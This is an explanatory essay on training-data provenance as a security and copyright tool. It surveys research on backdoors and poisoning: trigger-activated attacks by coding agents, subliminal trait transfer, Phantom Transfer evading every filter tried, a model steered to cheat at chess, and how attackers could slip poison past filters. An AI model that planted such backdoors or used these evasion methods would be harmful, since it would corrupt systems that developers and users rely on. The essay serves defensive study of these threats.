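LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after matching the entries against lists from child-protection organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and removing 2,236 links. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new list and delete the same entries, but this did not change models that had already trained on the images.

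This case fits neither side of the provenance dispute well. Copyright was not the issue, because paying a photographer would not have made the images lawful. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted the images to give a model hidden behaviour. They harmed the children pictured and risked making image models better at producing more abuse material.

Even so, the LAION case is the strongest real example of a provenance record making training data safer. Thiel could investigate because LAION had published the addresses. If it had described its sources only by category, as OpenAI does for the sites it crawls, no outsider could have done the same work. But the addresses alone were not enough. They had been public for more than a year and a half before his report, and he also needed a database of known abuse images. No comparable database exists for backdoors, which an attacker can write from scratch.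 Publishing the addresses also created a risk, because live ones can lead people to the images.

### How much does the lack of cases prove?

Sceptics can fairly point out that confirmed cases of damage from poisoned training data remain few after years of alarming experiments. Even Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, when announcing what they believed was a real attack, wrote that well-documented cases had been "few and far between".

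The usual reply is that a good backdoor stays hidden. Banerjee calls this survivorship bias in a separate essay on sabotage, arguing that nobody hears about the most successful operations because victims don't want to publicise them and attackers have no reason to. The experiment by Syros and colleagues shows how well a backdoor can hide. In one version, the trigger made the larger model attack in 95% of tests when the model was running in Anthropic's Claude Code program with a particular tool available. When the researchers removed the tool or switched to another program, the trigger never worked.

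The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against backdoors if people would be likely to notice them. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers had compromised 20 widely used models. If each backdoor had a one in ten chance of being discovered, the chance that all 20 would stay secret is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If each had a one in a hundred chance, the figure would be about 82%. Using a backdoor makes discovery more likely, because the attacker has to steal or break something and the victim may then investigate, even if they blame the wrong cause at first. The sceptic's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that attackers are already using many backdoors, but little reason to doubt that a few are lying dormant.

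The reply explains why there could be backdoors that nobody has found, but it provides no evidence that any exist, so it gives no one a reason to change their mind about how likely they are.

Actively looking for backdoors would tell us more than the absence of reported cases does. Carlini and colleagues searched for earlier domain-buying attacks and found none, which is modest evidence that such attacks weren't common. Tools for examining finished models are also improving. AI News reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Real attackers may design backdoors that such a scanner misses, but running it on the thousand most downloaded open models and publishing the results would give both sides better evidence.

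## What can a provenance record do for security?

Provenance records help much more with tracing a backdoor to its source than with detecting it. If a scanner found a backdoor in a popular model, the records could help the developer work out which data caused it and which other models were trained on the same data. They can also show that someone has altered a dataset, help a developer keep out data from sources it doesn't trust, and let outsiders check what a developer says about its training data.

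### Showing that someone changed the data

The simplest protection is to hash each document at collection and compare the result with a new hash just before training. For a large dataset, a developer can combine the hashes in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, called the root, remains. The root changes if anyone alters one character of one document. To check one document in a billion against the root, the developer needs only about 30 other hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below.

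An insider who can edit the data may be able to edit the hashes too. A digital signature on the root, which security agencies also recommend, stops this unless the insider has the signer's private key. Banerjee and Aarne would add storage that nobody can overwrite and a rule that more than one person must approve any change to a dataset.

The record has to cover processing as well as storage, or a legitimate filtering step will look like tampering. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that the developer publish a manifest that ties the dataset's root to its sources, to hashes of the code that processed it and to rules about which data is eligible. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) extends the record into training with a ledger in which each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash. An auditor recomputes the dataset's root, replays the chain from the untrained model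 to the finished one, and checks whether the last hash matches, which it won't if someone has altered an entry in the middle. But the ledger builds its root from document IDs, so it would reveal a change to a document's text only if the ID depended on the text.

These checks are probably most valuable in post-training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, and they suspect that developers vet this data less carefully than web data. An insider who added 200 examples to a finished dataset would change its root hash. But hashes can't help with web text that was poisoned before the crawler collected it.

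### Refusing data by source and age

A developer that records the address and collection time of every page can exclude some sites and use fewer pages from sites it doesn't know.

The date a page was collected matters because someone who buys an expired domain, as Carlini and colleagues did, controls only what crawlers collect after the sale. A developer that knew the sale date could keep the pages collected before it and drop the later ones. For Wikipedia, the developer could use only revisions that had stood for a week, which would exclude bad edits that other editors remove within minutes.

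There is little direct evidence on how well such rules work against poisoning, but it is easy to estimate how much more poisoned text an attacker would have to plant. If a developer used only one in ten pages from unfamiliar sites, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to get 2,500 into the pool. Filters that examine the text itself have a similar effect. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter catching 99.9% of poisoned text would force an attacker to plant a thousand times as much, although this would still be only about 0.0003% of a very large training set. If the filter and the source rule worked independently, the attacker would have to plant ten thousand times as much.

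The rule would also discard nine-tenths of the honest pages on unfamiliar sites. On obscure subjects, such sites may hold most of the available pages, so a few false articles on a better-known site would then make up a larger share of the training data. It would be better for a developer to set different limits for different subjects than to apply one rule to the whole web.

Data from contractors needs a different kind of check, because the developer may never see how the contractor produced it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that suppliers could provide auditable custody records, but say the methods for this need more research.

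### Which model wrote the synthetic data?

Synthetic data has no web address, so the most useful information to record is the name and version of the model that wrote each example. Banerjee and Aarne call this critical because of subliminal learning. A model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, and a second model that trains on the text acquires the trait anyway. The text looks harmless, so reading it wouldn't help a developer decide what to remove.

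The effect occurs only if both models derive from the same base model. A developer that knows which model wrote each example can therefore pick out the risky ones, which come from models that share the new model's base. OpenAI's earlier GPT models wrote some of the data for GPT-6 Astra, but the company hasn't said whether any of them shares its base model.

The record also helps if a developer later discovers that one of its models was compromised. The developer can use it to find everything that model wrote and every newer model trained on that writing. Without the record, the developer may have no way to separate the compromised model's writing from the rest of the synthetic data.

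### From a bad answer to the data behind it

Tracing usually begins when somebody notices a model misbehaving. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested a tracing system called CodeTracer on models that complete a programmer's code. They fine-tuned the models on 80,000 clean files and, in most tests, 20 poisoned ones that taught the model to suggest insecure code. CodeTracer starts with one bad suggestion that a user has reported. A language model describes what makes the suggestion unsafe, a search finds the 500 training files most similar to it, and the language model reads each one to judge whether it does the same unsafe thing.

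Across eight kinds of attack, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the team removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time. CodeTracer also worked when the team raised the number of clean files to eight million.

In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. These false positives hardly matter to a developer that only wants to delete suspicious files, but they make CodeTracer's results a poor basis for accusing the people who wrote the files. Gao and colleagues also warn that an attacker could submit a false report, and suggest that a person review reports first.

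CodeTracer needs only the training set, which the developer must have kept. It doesn't use information about where a file came from. Provenance becomes useful once CodeTracer has found the files, because the developer can then look up who contributed them, what else those people contributed and which other models trained on that material.

This kind of search depends on the poisoned data resembling the bad output, which it doesn't always do. Data attribution methods instead estimate how each training example affects the model. Many use gradients, which describe how training on an example would change each of the model's parameters. If a training example and a bad answer would push the parameters in similar directions, the example may have helped cause the answer.

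*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after training on insecure code. It compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, the latter not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

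The method takes little compute because it computes gradients for only the last four blocks of the network and then compresses them. The team used it to process all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular post-training dataset, in 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched a collection of unsafe answers, then trained several small models on the rest. An automated jailbreak succeeded against the Qwen model 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% when the model trained on the full dataset. When a language model instead chose which 20% to remove by judging the text, the rate barely fell, to 47.3%. The models kept most of their abilities.

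Nobody had planted a backdoor in Tulu 3, however, and the team removed almost 188,000 examples. Finding 250 poisoned documents would take far more precision. Even at the Mistral model's rate, an average of about 135,000 out of a million clean examples would rank above a poisoned one.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on backdoors. They poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, then used several methods to rank the examples most likely to be responsible for the backdoor. With six established methods based on parameter gradients, poisoned examples made up between 2.5% and 10% of the top 100. Picking at random would have given 5%, so most of these methods were almost useless for the task.

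The team's own method, RepT, uses the model's internal state just before it answers and how that state would have to change to produce the answer. At least 99.9% of the 100 training examples it ranked highest were poisoned. In a related test, searching for harmful examples in the training data of a 70-billion-parameter model took about five hours. But one example in twenty was poisoned in the backdoor test, so finding them was much easier than finding a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would be.

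All of these experiments searched fine-tuning data. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached, searching ten billion pretraining documents of similar length would take about 87,000 chip-hours, which a large lab could afford. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle, and provenance might help with it. If the poisoned pages all came from one website, their scores as a group might make the site stand out, even if no single page did.

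### A source turns out to be bad six months later

Suppose a developer finishes training a coding model in January. In July, a security firm reports that a website of programming tutorials changed owners the year before, and that the new owner has been adding pages designed to make coding agents run a malicious command.

If the developer has an entry for every document, its staff can search for the site's address. Suppose they find 12,000 pages, 400 of them crawled after the sale, and the processing log shows that 310 of those passed filtering. If none had passed, the staff could rule out this route within hours. The training logs show that the 310 pages were also used to train a smaller model, and that the coding model has since written synthetic data for a third model.

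The staff can now read the 310 pages and look for a trigger. The record does help with detection here, but only because somebody else had already raised the alarm. Testing three models for a suspected trigger is routine, unlike searching for an unknown one. If the trigger works, the developer can block it in products already in use while it decides what to retrain.

Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model may not save much work. If the developer shuffled its pretraining data, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 310 pages appeared in the first 1% of training. In that case, the last copy saved before any of them appeared would be almost untrained.

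If the pages had entered only in a later stage, the developer would have less training to repeat. For Olmo 3, repeating the stage just after pretraining would take less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, though the developer would also have to redo every stage after it. A developer that can't afford to start again could try to train the behaviour away and test the model with the known trigger, but the pages might also have planted triggers it doesn't know about.

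Suppose the developer kept its training text but not the addresses. It could download old copies of the site from Common Crawl and search for matching passages. This would find some of the pages, but it would miss any that only the developer's own crawler had collected or that processing had changed too much to match. If the developer had thrown away the training text as well, it could still test its models for triggers that appear in the archived copies. If no trigger worked, the developer wouldn't know whether the models had never seen the poisoned pages or it had tried the wrong triggers.

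The necessary records take up little storage. Each document's address, collection time and hash need roughly 200 bytes, so records for ten billion documents would take about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Banerjee and Aarne warn of major storage bottlenecks if developers try to save the full state of the model at every training step, but this example doesn't require that. The developer can work out which pages went into which batch using only the list of documents and the random seed, the number that determined their order.

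### Checking what a developer says it trained on

A developer investigating its own model has little reason to fake the records, but a regulator or customer may want proof that they are true. Repeating the training run to check them would take far too much computation to do often, so researchers have looked for checks that need less.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give an auditor a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved during training. The developer also has to calculate its random seed from hashes of the data. The seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents, so changing one character of the dataset would completely change the order. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits a finished model.

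The auditor then uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, an effect that soon fades. Each saved copy of the model should therefore be best at predicting the data used just before it was saved. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, checking for this pattern exposed fake copies of the model, as well as data that the developer claimed to have used but had skipped. The new checks used about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training.

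They couldn't reveal data that the developer had left out of the transcript, because the auditor can't test for text it doesn't know about. To find such data, the auditor has to repeat suspicious stretches of the training run and compare the results. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that small additions could still escape detection, and that their method therefore couldn't yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations, which are what the two sides of the provenance dispute would mainly use it to find.

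*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method aimed specifically at backdoors that checks individual training steps during the run. For each step, the developer reports the batch of data, the settings, the random seeds and the model's parameters before and after. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer or layers, then measures the distance between the resulting parameters and the developer's. If the developer secretly used a poisoned batch, the parameters won't match.

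The team tested four models with 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. In three of them, the mismatch was clear when 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned. In the fourth, it appeared only at 50%, unless the auditor recomputed a few more layers. Some checks took a third as long as the training step, so checking every step would add at least 30% or so to the total computing time. The method also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the developer, and it became less reliable when the team checked several steps at once.

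A more basic limitation is that the auditor only checks whether the developer's training matches what it declared. If a developer unknowingly trained on a poisoned web page, it would declare the page, the auditor would train on the same page, and the results would match. The check can catch a dishonest developer or employee, but not an outsider whose text is already in the declared data.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) made this kind of checking practical for larger models. Their software writes a signed entry for every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after, and replays about 1% of the updates. People can later check whether a particular text was in the training data, and in some settings whether it was absent. On models with up to two billion parameters, the software added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It also reliably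 caught undeclared additions, unlike the 2023 method.

The guarantee depends on how a dishonest developer spreads the hidden data across updates. If the developer used poisoned text in 250 separate updates, a check of 1% of updates would have a 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8%, chance of missing all of them. If all the poisoned text were in one update, the chance would be 99%. Liu and Sharma spread the hidden data evenly in their tests, so they don't show how well a concentrated attack would work. They also assume that the developer can't tamper with the checking software, which runs on the developer's own machines.

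The developer must not know in advance which parts of the run an auditor will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to its saved checkpoints by publishing a hash of them before a random draw decides which segments to rerun. Anyone who wanted to cheat would therefore have to do it without knowing which segments would be checked.

Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would reveal neither the data nor the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced an answer, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. Liu and Sharma report that one system needs just under a second per update for a model with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a day per update.

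*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to the model. *ZKPROV* (2025) tries to save work by proving that a model was trained on an authorised dataset, without proving every training step.

In another system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its dataset and model in advance, and auditors can then request calculations on them. If this became affordable for large models, a developer could prove to a publisher how many of the publisher's articles were in the training set, or prove to a security team that the set contained no pages from a compromised site, without showing either of them the rest of the data.

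## What gets past a complete provenance record?

A developer could prove every entry in its provenance record and still have trained on poisoned data, because the record can accurately list the source of a malicious document. This is the most serious technical objection to treating provenance as a safety requirement, since more careful record-keeping wouldn't solve the problem.

### Data that was malicious from the start

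Hashes catch tampering after collection, but if a document was malicious when its author published it, the hash will match forever.

The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment was of this kind. One example was a note, like those programmers attach to code changes, that described a routine repair and presented the attacker's command as part of it. If someone had posted that note on a public code site, a crawler would have recorded the correct address, time and hash.

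The team also tried fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger. These worked much less well than the prose documents and are easier to filter out because they are formatted as chats, so an attacker doesn't have to give up effectiveness to avoid detection.

A trusted employee can poison data before anyone hashes it. If the employee's job is to write training examples, the poisoned examples enter the record under a real name with the proper approvals, and the hash then protects them too. Banerjee and Aarne point out that insiders can also study the developer's filters and write examples that pass, or secretly make a filter less accurate. They suggest occasionally planting known bad examples to check that the filter still catches them.

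An outside supplier poses the same problem, since the record will correctly list the company that delivered the data. Users can pose it too. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers could get a chatbot to give biased answers and then use real accounts to give those answers a thumbs-up, so that the developer trains the next model to produce more of them.

Selecting certain items from a dataset can cause problems even when every item is genuine. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used an existing selection technique on a public dataset of about 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They picked 25,000 pairs that favoured flattery and another 25,000 that favoured malice, although pairs chosen this way appear unrelated to either trait. Models trained on each selection shifted towards the corresponding trait, including models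 unrelated to the one that had scored the pairs. A record of where each pair came from would show nothing wrong. Only a record of how the pairs were selected could raise suspicion, and the reader would have to understand what the selection did.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, makes it important to record which model wrote synthetic data. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) describes the best-known example. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers began to prefer owls too. The preference did not transfer when the two models were built on different base models, as when GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them.

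A proof in the original research helps explain why the base model matters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that if two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any text the first generates will move the second closer to it, whatever the text is about. The effect is weaker between unrelated models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the signal relies on components specific to each model.

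Dubiński and colleagues found that a backdoor can pass between models in the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. They taught a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences. They trained fresh copies of the original model on these numbers, which contained no names and no French. The copies learned the backdoor only partially. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the model that wrote the numbers, and on none of the other prompts.

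In that test, the copies learned from the probabilities the first model gave each possible next number, which is more information than the numbers alone. With only the numbers, the team needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, and the French rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The team also steered a model to cheat at chess, and copies trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim that such transfer matters in commercial training.

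Subliminal learning now seems much more likely between models that share a base, but it doesn't seem to strictly require one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on numbers written by models with a favourite animal. They counted how many of the trained models preferred that animal more than every comparison model did. When both models were the same, 97% passed this test, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among those that passed. When the models had different architectures, 14% passed, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. That 14% is far more than chance would produce, though some of the strongest transfers between different models came after training so long that it damaged the model's general ability.

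Synthetic text is therefore still most suspect when it comes from a model closely related to the new one, but text from an unrelated model isn't necessarily safe.

### Phantom Transfer

A related attack works well across model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Models trained on this data, which seemed to teach only brevity, also developed a liking for a hidden target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked up these preferences even from a set of answers written by Google's Gemma 3.

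The attack survived all 11 data-level defences the team tried. Ten were serious attempts to find or disrupt the poison, and the other was a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. One filter was a language model that had been given the target and a description of how the attack worked. The same kinds of filter removed every example of a conventional backdoor that used an odd trigger word.

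The defences did have some effect. When another model paraphrased every answer, the share of tests in which GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan as its favourite fell from 78% with the control to 24%. For Stalin it fell from 59% to 22%, but for the United Kingdom it rose from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples stopped the Stalin attack completely and cut the rate for Catholicism from 66% to 34% and for Reagan from 78% to 56%, but left the United Kingdom at 36%. A defender would have to know the target in advance to build that classifier. Paraphrasing works much better against ordinary subliminal learning, where it destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

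Draganov and colleagues tested Phantom Transfer only in fine-tuning, and in most tests every example in the dataset was poisoned. When they mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage that were poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for gibberish, where success depended on the number of poisoned documents. So there is no evidence that someone could carry out Phantom Transfer by posting a few hundred web pages. A company that sells complete fine-tuning datasets could do it much more easily.

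The planted behaviour was also mild. The team showed that models can acquire a hidden preference, including one that appears mainly when the prompt mentions Reagan, but it didn't try to plant malicious commands or insecure code. It also didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned data.

Draganov and colleagues still recommend using provenance, combined with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the trained model.

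### How accurate would a filter have to be?

Most poison is probably easier to detect than Phantom Transfer, but at the scale of a frontier model even a very good filter can let an attack through. Banerjee and Aarne assume that the 250 documents that made models write gibberish averaged 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 in total. An attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens to get that many past a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text.

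For comparison, a hypothetical model of five trillion parameters would train on 100 trillion tokens, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

| Share of poison the filter catches | Tokens the attacker must plant | Documents | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287,000 | 250 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 29 million | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287 million | 250,000 | 0.00029% |

The percentages make the attack look easier than it is, because an attacker's effort depends on the number of documents. Placing 250,000 of them is much harder than placing 250. Writing that many, 287 million tokens in all, would cost a little over $1,000 at the price that Alber and colleagues estimated for fake medical articles. Getting them onto pages that the developer collects would be harder.

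The calculation assumes that the number of documents needed stays the same in a model nearly 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. If larger models need more, the attack gets harder. Document length matters less. The documents in the experiment actually averaged 1,680 tokens, which would raise the 287 million figure to 420 million but leave the number of documents unchanged.

The assumption that every poisoned document has the same chance of being caught is more doubtful. An attacker who learns what the filter looks for can write documents that it almost never catches. A filter might stop 99.9% of carelessly written poisoned documents but none of the carefully written ones, in which case 250 careful ones would still be enough to poison the model. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret.

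Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes clean text by mistake, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean text, it would discard a trillion clean tokens to remove 287 million poisoned ones, or about 3,500 clean tokens for each poisoned one. It wouldn't be practical for people to check the flagged text first, because it would amount to some 870 million documents of average length.

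The mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly either. A filter that looks for text telling people to download and run a script would flag many genuine installation guides, which a coding model needs. A less strict filter would flag fewer of them but miss more poisoned text.

### How provenance narrows the search

Defenders of the safety view can reply that a developer can filter some documents more strictly than others. Suppose a developer's records show that 5% of its corpus came from unfamiliar or recently sold websites. If it ran the strict filter on only that 5%, a 1% error rate would discard 50 billion clean tokens instead of a trillion. The developer could then use a stricter filter than would be practical for the whole corpus.

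This helps only if the poison is in the 5%. An attacker who guesses the rule will instead try to get material onto an established site, perhaps by contributing to a well-known code project. That is harder than buying an old domain, so the rule still has some value, but the developer can't tell from the record whether anyone has succeeded.

The case for provenance is stronger for synthetic data. If a model with a hidden trait wrote a million harmless-looking maths solutions, that model's name in the provenance record may be the developer's only warning. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to be especially careful with text written by the model they are training. But the name is a warning only if somebody suspects that the model is compromised.

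Researchers have begun to find hidden traits in the data itself. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning, but Hu, Koyejo and Potts have since developed one. Their method, SALVE, searches for the instruction that would best explain a given model-written dataset. On number sequences from models with a preference for a particular animal, its instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also often identified the trait behind the selected preference pairs, even when it used a different model from the one that scored them.

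SALVE has so far been tested only on datasets that researchers built to contain a hidden trait. It also tends to detect the most noticeable effect in a dataset, so it could miss a subtle backdoor.

Egan and colleagues took a different approach that relies directly on provenance. They train copies of a base model on several datasets that one model wrote, such as number sequences, news summaries and maths solutions. Each dataset teaches a different skill, so any change shared by every copy is likely to be a trait of the model that wrote the data. The team used this method to find and remove animal preferences without knowing in advance what they were, with almost no loss of ability at the tasks.

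A developer can use this method only if it knows which datasets came from the same model, and whether that model was built on the same base model as the developer's own. The team has tested the method on only one model, which has seven billion parameters, and has not tested it on backdoors. Still, the method can make provenance records useful for detection, where they are otherwise weak.

### Testing and inspecting the finished model

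The main alternative to controlling the data is to examine the model after training. An auditor can give the model prompts and judge its answers, or analyse its weights and the activity inside the network.

Behavioural testing works best on traits that show up all the time. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used another model to judge the replies. The judge flagged every evaluation of a model with a plain preference for Reagan, but it also flagged 30% of evaluations of the clean model, so a developer would have to investigate many false alarms. Petri, an automated auditing tool that questions a model over several turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

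Direct questioning did substantially worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger, which is the usual problem with backdoors.

Banerjee and Aarne consider behavioural tests inadequate for this reason. They are more hopeful about inspecting a model's internals, which can often find backdoors that behavioural tests miss, since the auditor may not need to know the trigger. Microsoft's backdoor scanner is an early example. But thorough inspection of a frontier model would be expensive, and attackers could design backdoors to avoid whatever the auditors look for. Inspection also requires access to the weights, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

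The table compares what each method could do about the problems above, and about an attacker who edits the weights directly.

| Problem | Provenance record | Testing behaviour | Inspecting internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a document after collection | Detects it if the developer kept hashes | Detects only visible effects | May detect a resulting backdoor |
| A web page was malicious when published | Gives the source but no warning | Unlikely to find a backdoor without its trigger | May find the backdoor |
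| An insider or supplier wrote bad examples | Shows who supplied them | Unlikely to find a backdoor without its trigger | May find the backdoor |
| Synthetic data carried a hidden trait | Shows which model wrote the data | Better at finding constant traits than triggered ones | Has found simple preferences in small tests |
| Someone edited the weights directly | Data records show nothing | Unlikely to find a backdoor without its trigger | May find the backdoor |

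A model audit can therefore detect problems that the data records cannot show. But once an audit finds a backdoor, the developer still needs those records to trace its source.

The methods also work better together. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing every saved checkpoint of a model, not only the final one, and Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a developer saves a copy of its model before and after training on a dataset from an outside supplier. If the later copy reacts strangely to some prompts and the earlier one doesn't, the developer can narrow its search for the cause to the data used in between, provided it recorded exactly what that data was.

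## Why is provenance usually treated as a copyright matter?

People usually treat provenance as a copyright matter because copyright owners can enforce their claims. They have sued developers over where training data came from, and one developer settled for $1.5 billion. Confirmed victims of data poisoning, by contrast, are hard to find. Supporters of the copyright view can therefore argue that records of origin already have a proven legal use, without relying on the weaknesses of provenance as a security tool.

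### Why rights-holders want the records

A novelist whose book is in a training set is an identifiable person with a claim that a court can enforce. If she wins, US law allows an award of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Someone harmed by a backdoored coding agent is in a much weaker position, because they would have to discover that the model caused the harm and then work out who had corrupted it, and there is no fixed award to claim.

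The novelist can't pursue her claim unless she knows what the developer trained on. According to Longpre and colleagues, artists often say they want compensation, control and credit. Each requires different information. To ask for compensation, she has to know that the developer used her book. For credit, her name has to stay attached to the text as other people repackage it. Control is the most demanding, because she would need to know that the developer plans to use her book before training starts, while it can still be left out.

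Rights-holders have also led the public demand for disclosure. The law firm Slaughter and May says that developers became more reluctant to reveal their training data while rights-holders pressed to find out where their works had been used. It presents the EU's public training summary as an attempt to address both concerns. Security agencies also want records, but they mostly ask developers to keep and vouch for them rather than publish them. So the claim that rights-holders drive the demand is strong for publication but weaker for record-keeping.

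### Wrong licences on shared datasets

Much of what the public knows about the state of these records comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers. Its first large audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence they could find, then looked for one that the creator had applied to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, they classified it by the strictest.

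On the sites where people download these datasets, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. The team's research cut that to 30%. Of the Hugging Face licence labels it analysed, 66% gave a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. A company that filtered for "commercial use allowed" would therefore have collected data that the dataset authors had reserved for research.

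Such mistakes may carry more legal risk than using ordinary web text. Longpre and colleagues argue that fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, is unlikely to cover a developer who breaks the licence of a fine-tuning dataset, because the dataset's creators made it solely to train models.

The audit was designed for people managing legal risk, which limits its value for security. Practitioners told Mahari and colleagues that they considered a dataset's licences, source and creator, and whether other developers had already used it. Following other developers may be sensible when the danger is a lawsuit, but it would help a poisoned dataset spread. The audit recorded no file hashes, and its date field gives the time of publication, which wouldn't tell an investigator who controlled a website on the day someone copied it.

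### Websites that withdrew permission

The initiative's second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), covered about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources, and the team picked another 10,000 at random. The team used archived copies of each site to track its robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

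The team counted text as restricted if the site's robots.txt file fully blocked at least one of a set of crawlers run by AI companies and web archives. Restrictions rose sharply in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that website owners could block.

| Text restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three training sets | About 1% | 5–7% |
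| Text from the largest sources | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| Text from news sites among the largest sources | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Terms of service were stricter still, restricting the use of between 45% and 55% of the text in some way, although most crawlers ignore them. A site's terms often conflicted with its robots.txt file.

These figures are more than two years old, and the sudden change they describe may not have continued at the same pace. The team forecast that another 2% to 4% of all text would become restricted by April 2025.

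Website owners also blocked some crawlers more often than others. Among the largest sources in C4, sites with 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI, but only 13.3% blocked Common Crawl and 4.1% blocked Meta. If an owner blocks OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's, their pages may still end up in OpenAI's training data, because OpenAI trains on Common Crawl. To find out, the owner would need a record of how each page got there.

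The collection date matters as well. C4 contains pages collected in April 2019, when few of their owners had thought about AI training. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether the owners' silence amounted to consent. Anyone arguing either way about a particular page has to know when the crawler copied it.

The team expected that obeying the restrictions would shift training data away from news, forums and social media towards company websites and online shops. It is hard to say whether this would make poisoning easier, because developers would lose both news sites, where editors check what appears, and forums, where anyone can post.

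### One novel, bought and pirated

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, whether a copy was legal depended on where it came from, even when the text was the same. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from three pirate collections, the largest of which was Library Genesis. In 2024, it began buying millions of printed books, many second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

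Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* arrived both ways. Anthropic had three pirated copies and at least one scan of a copy it had bought.

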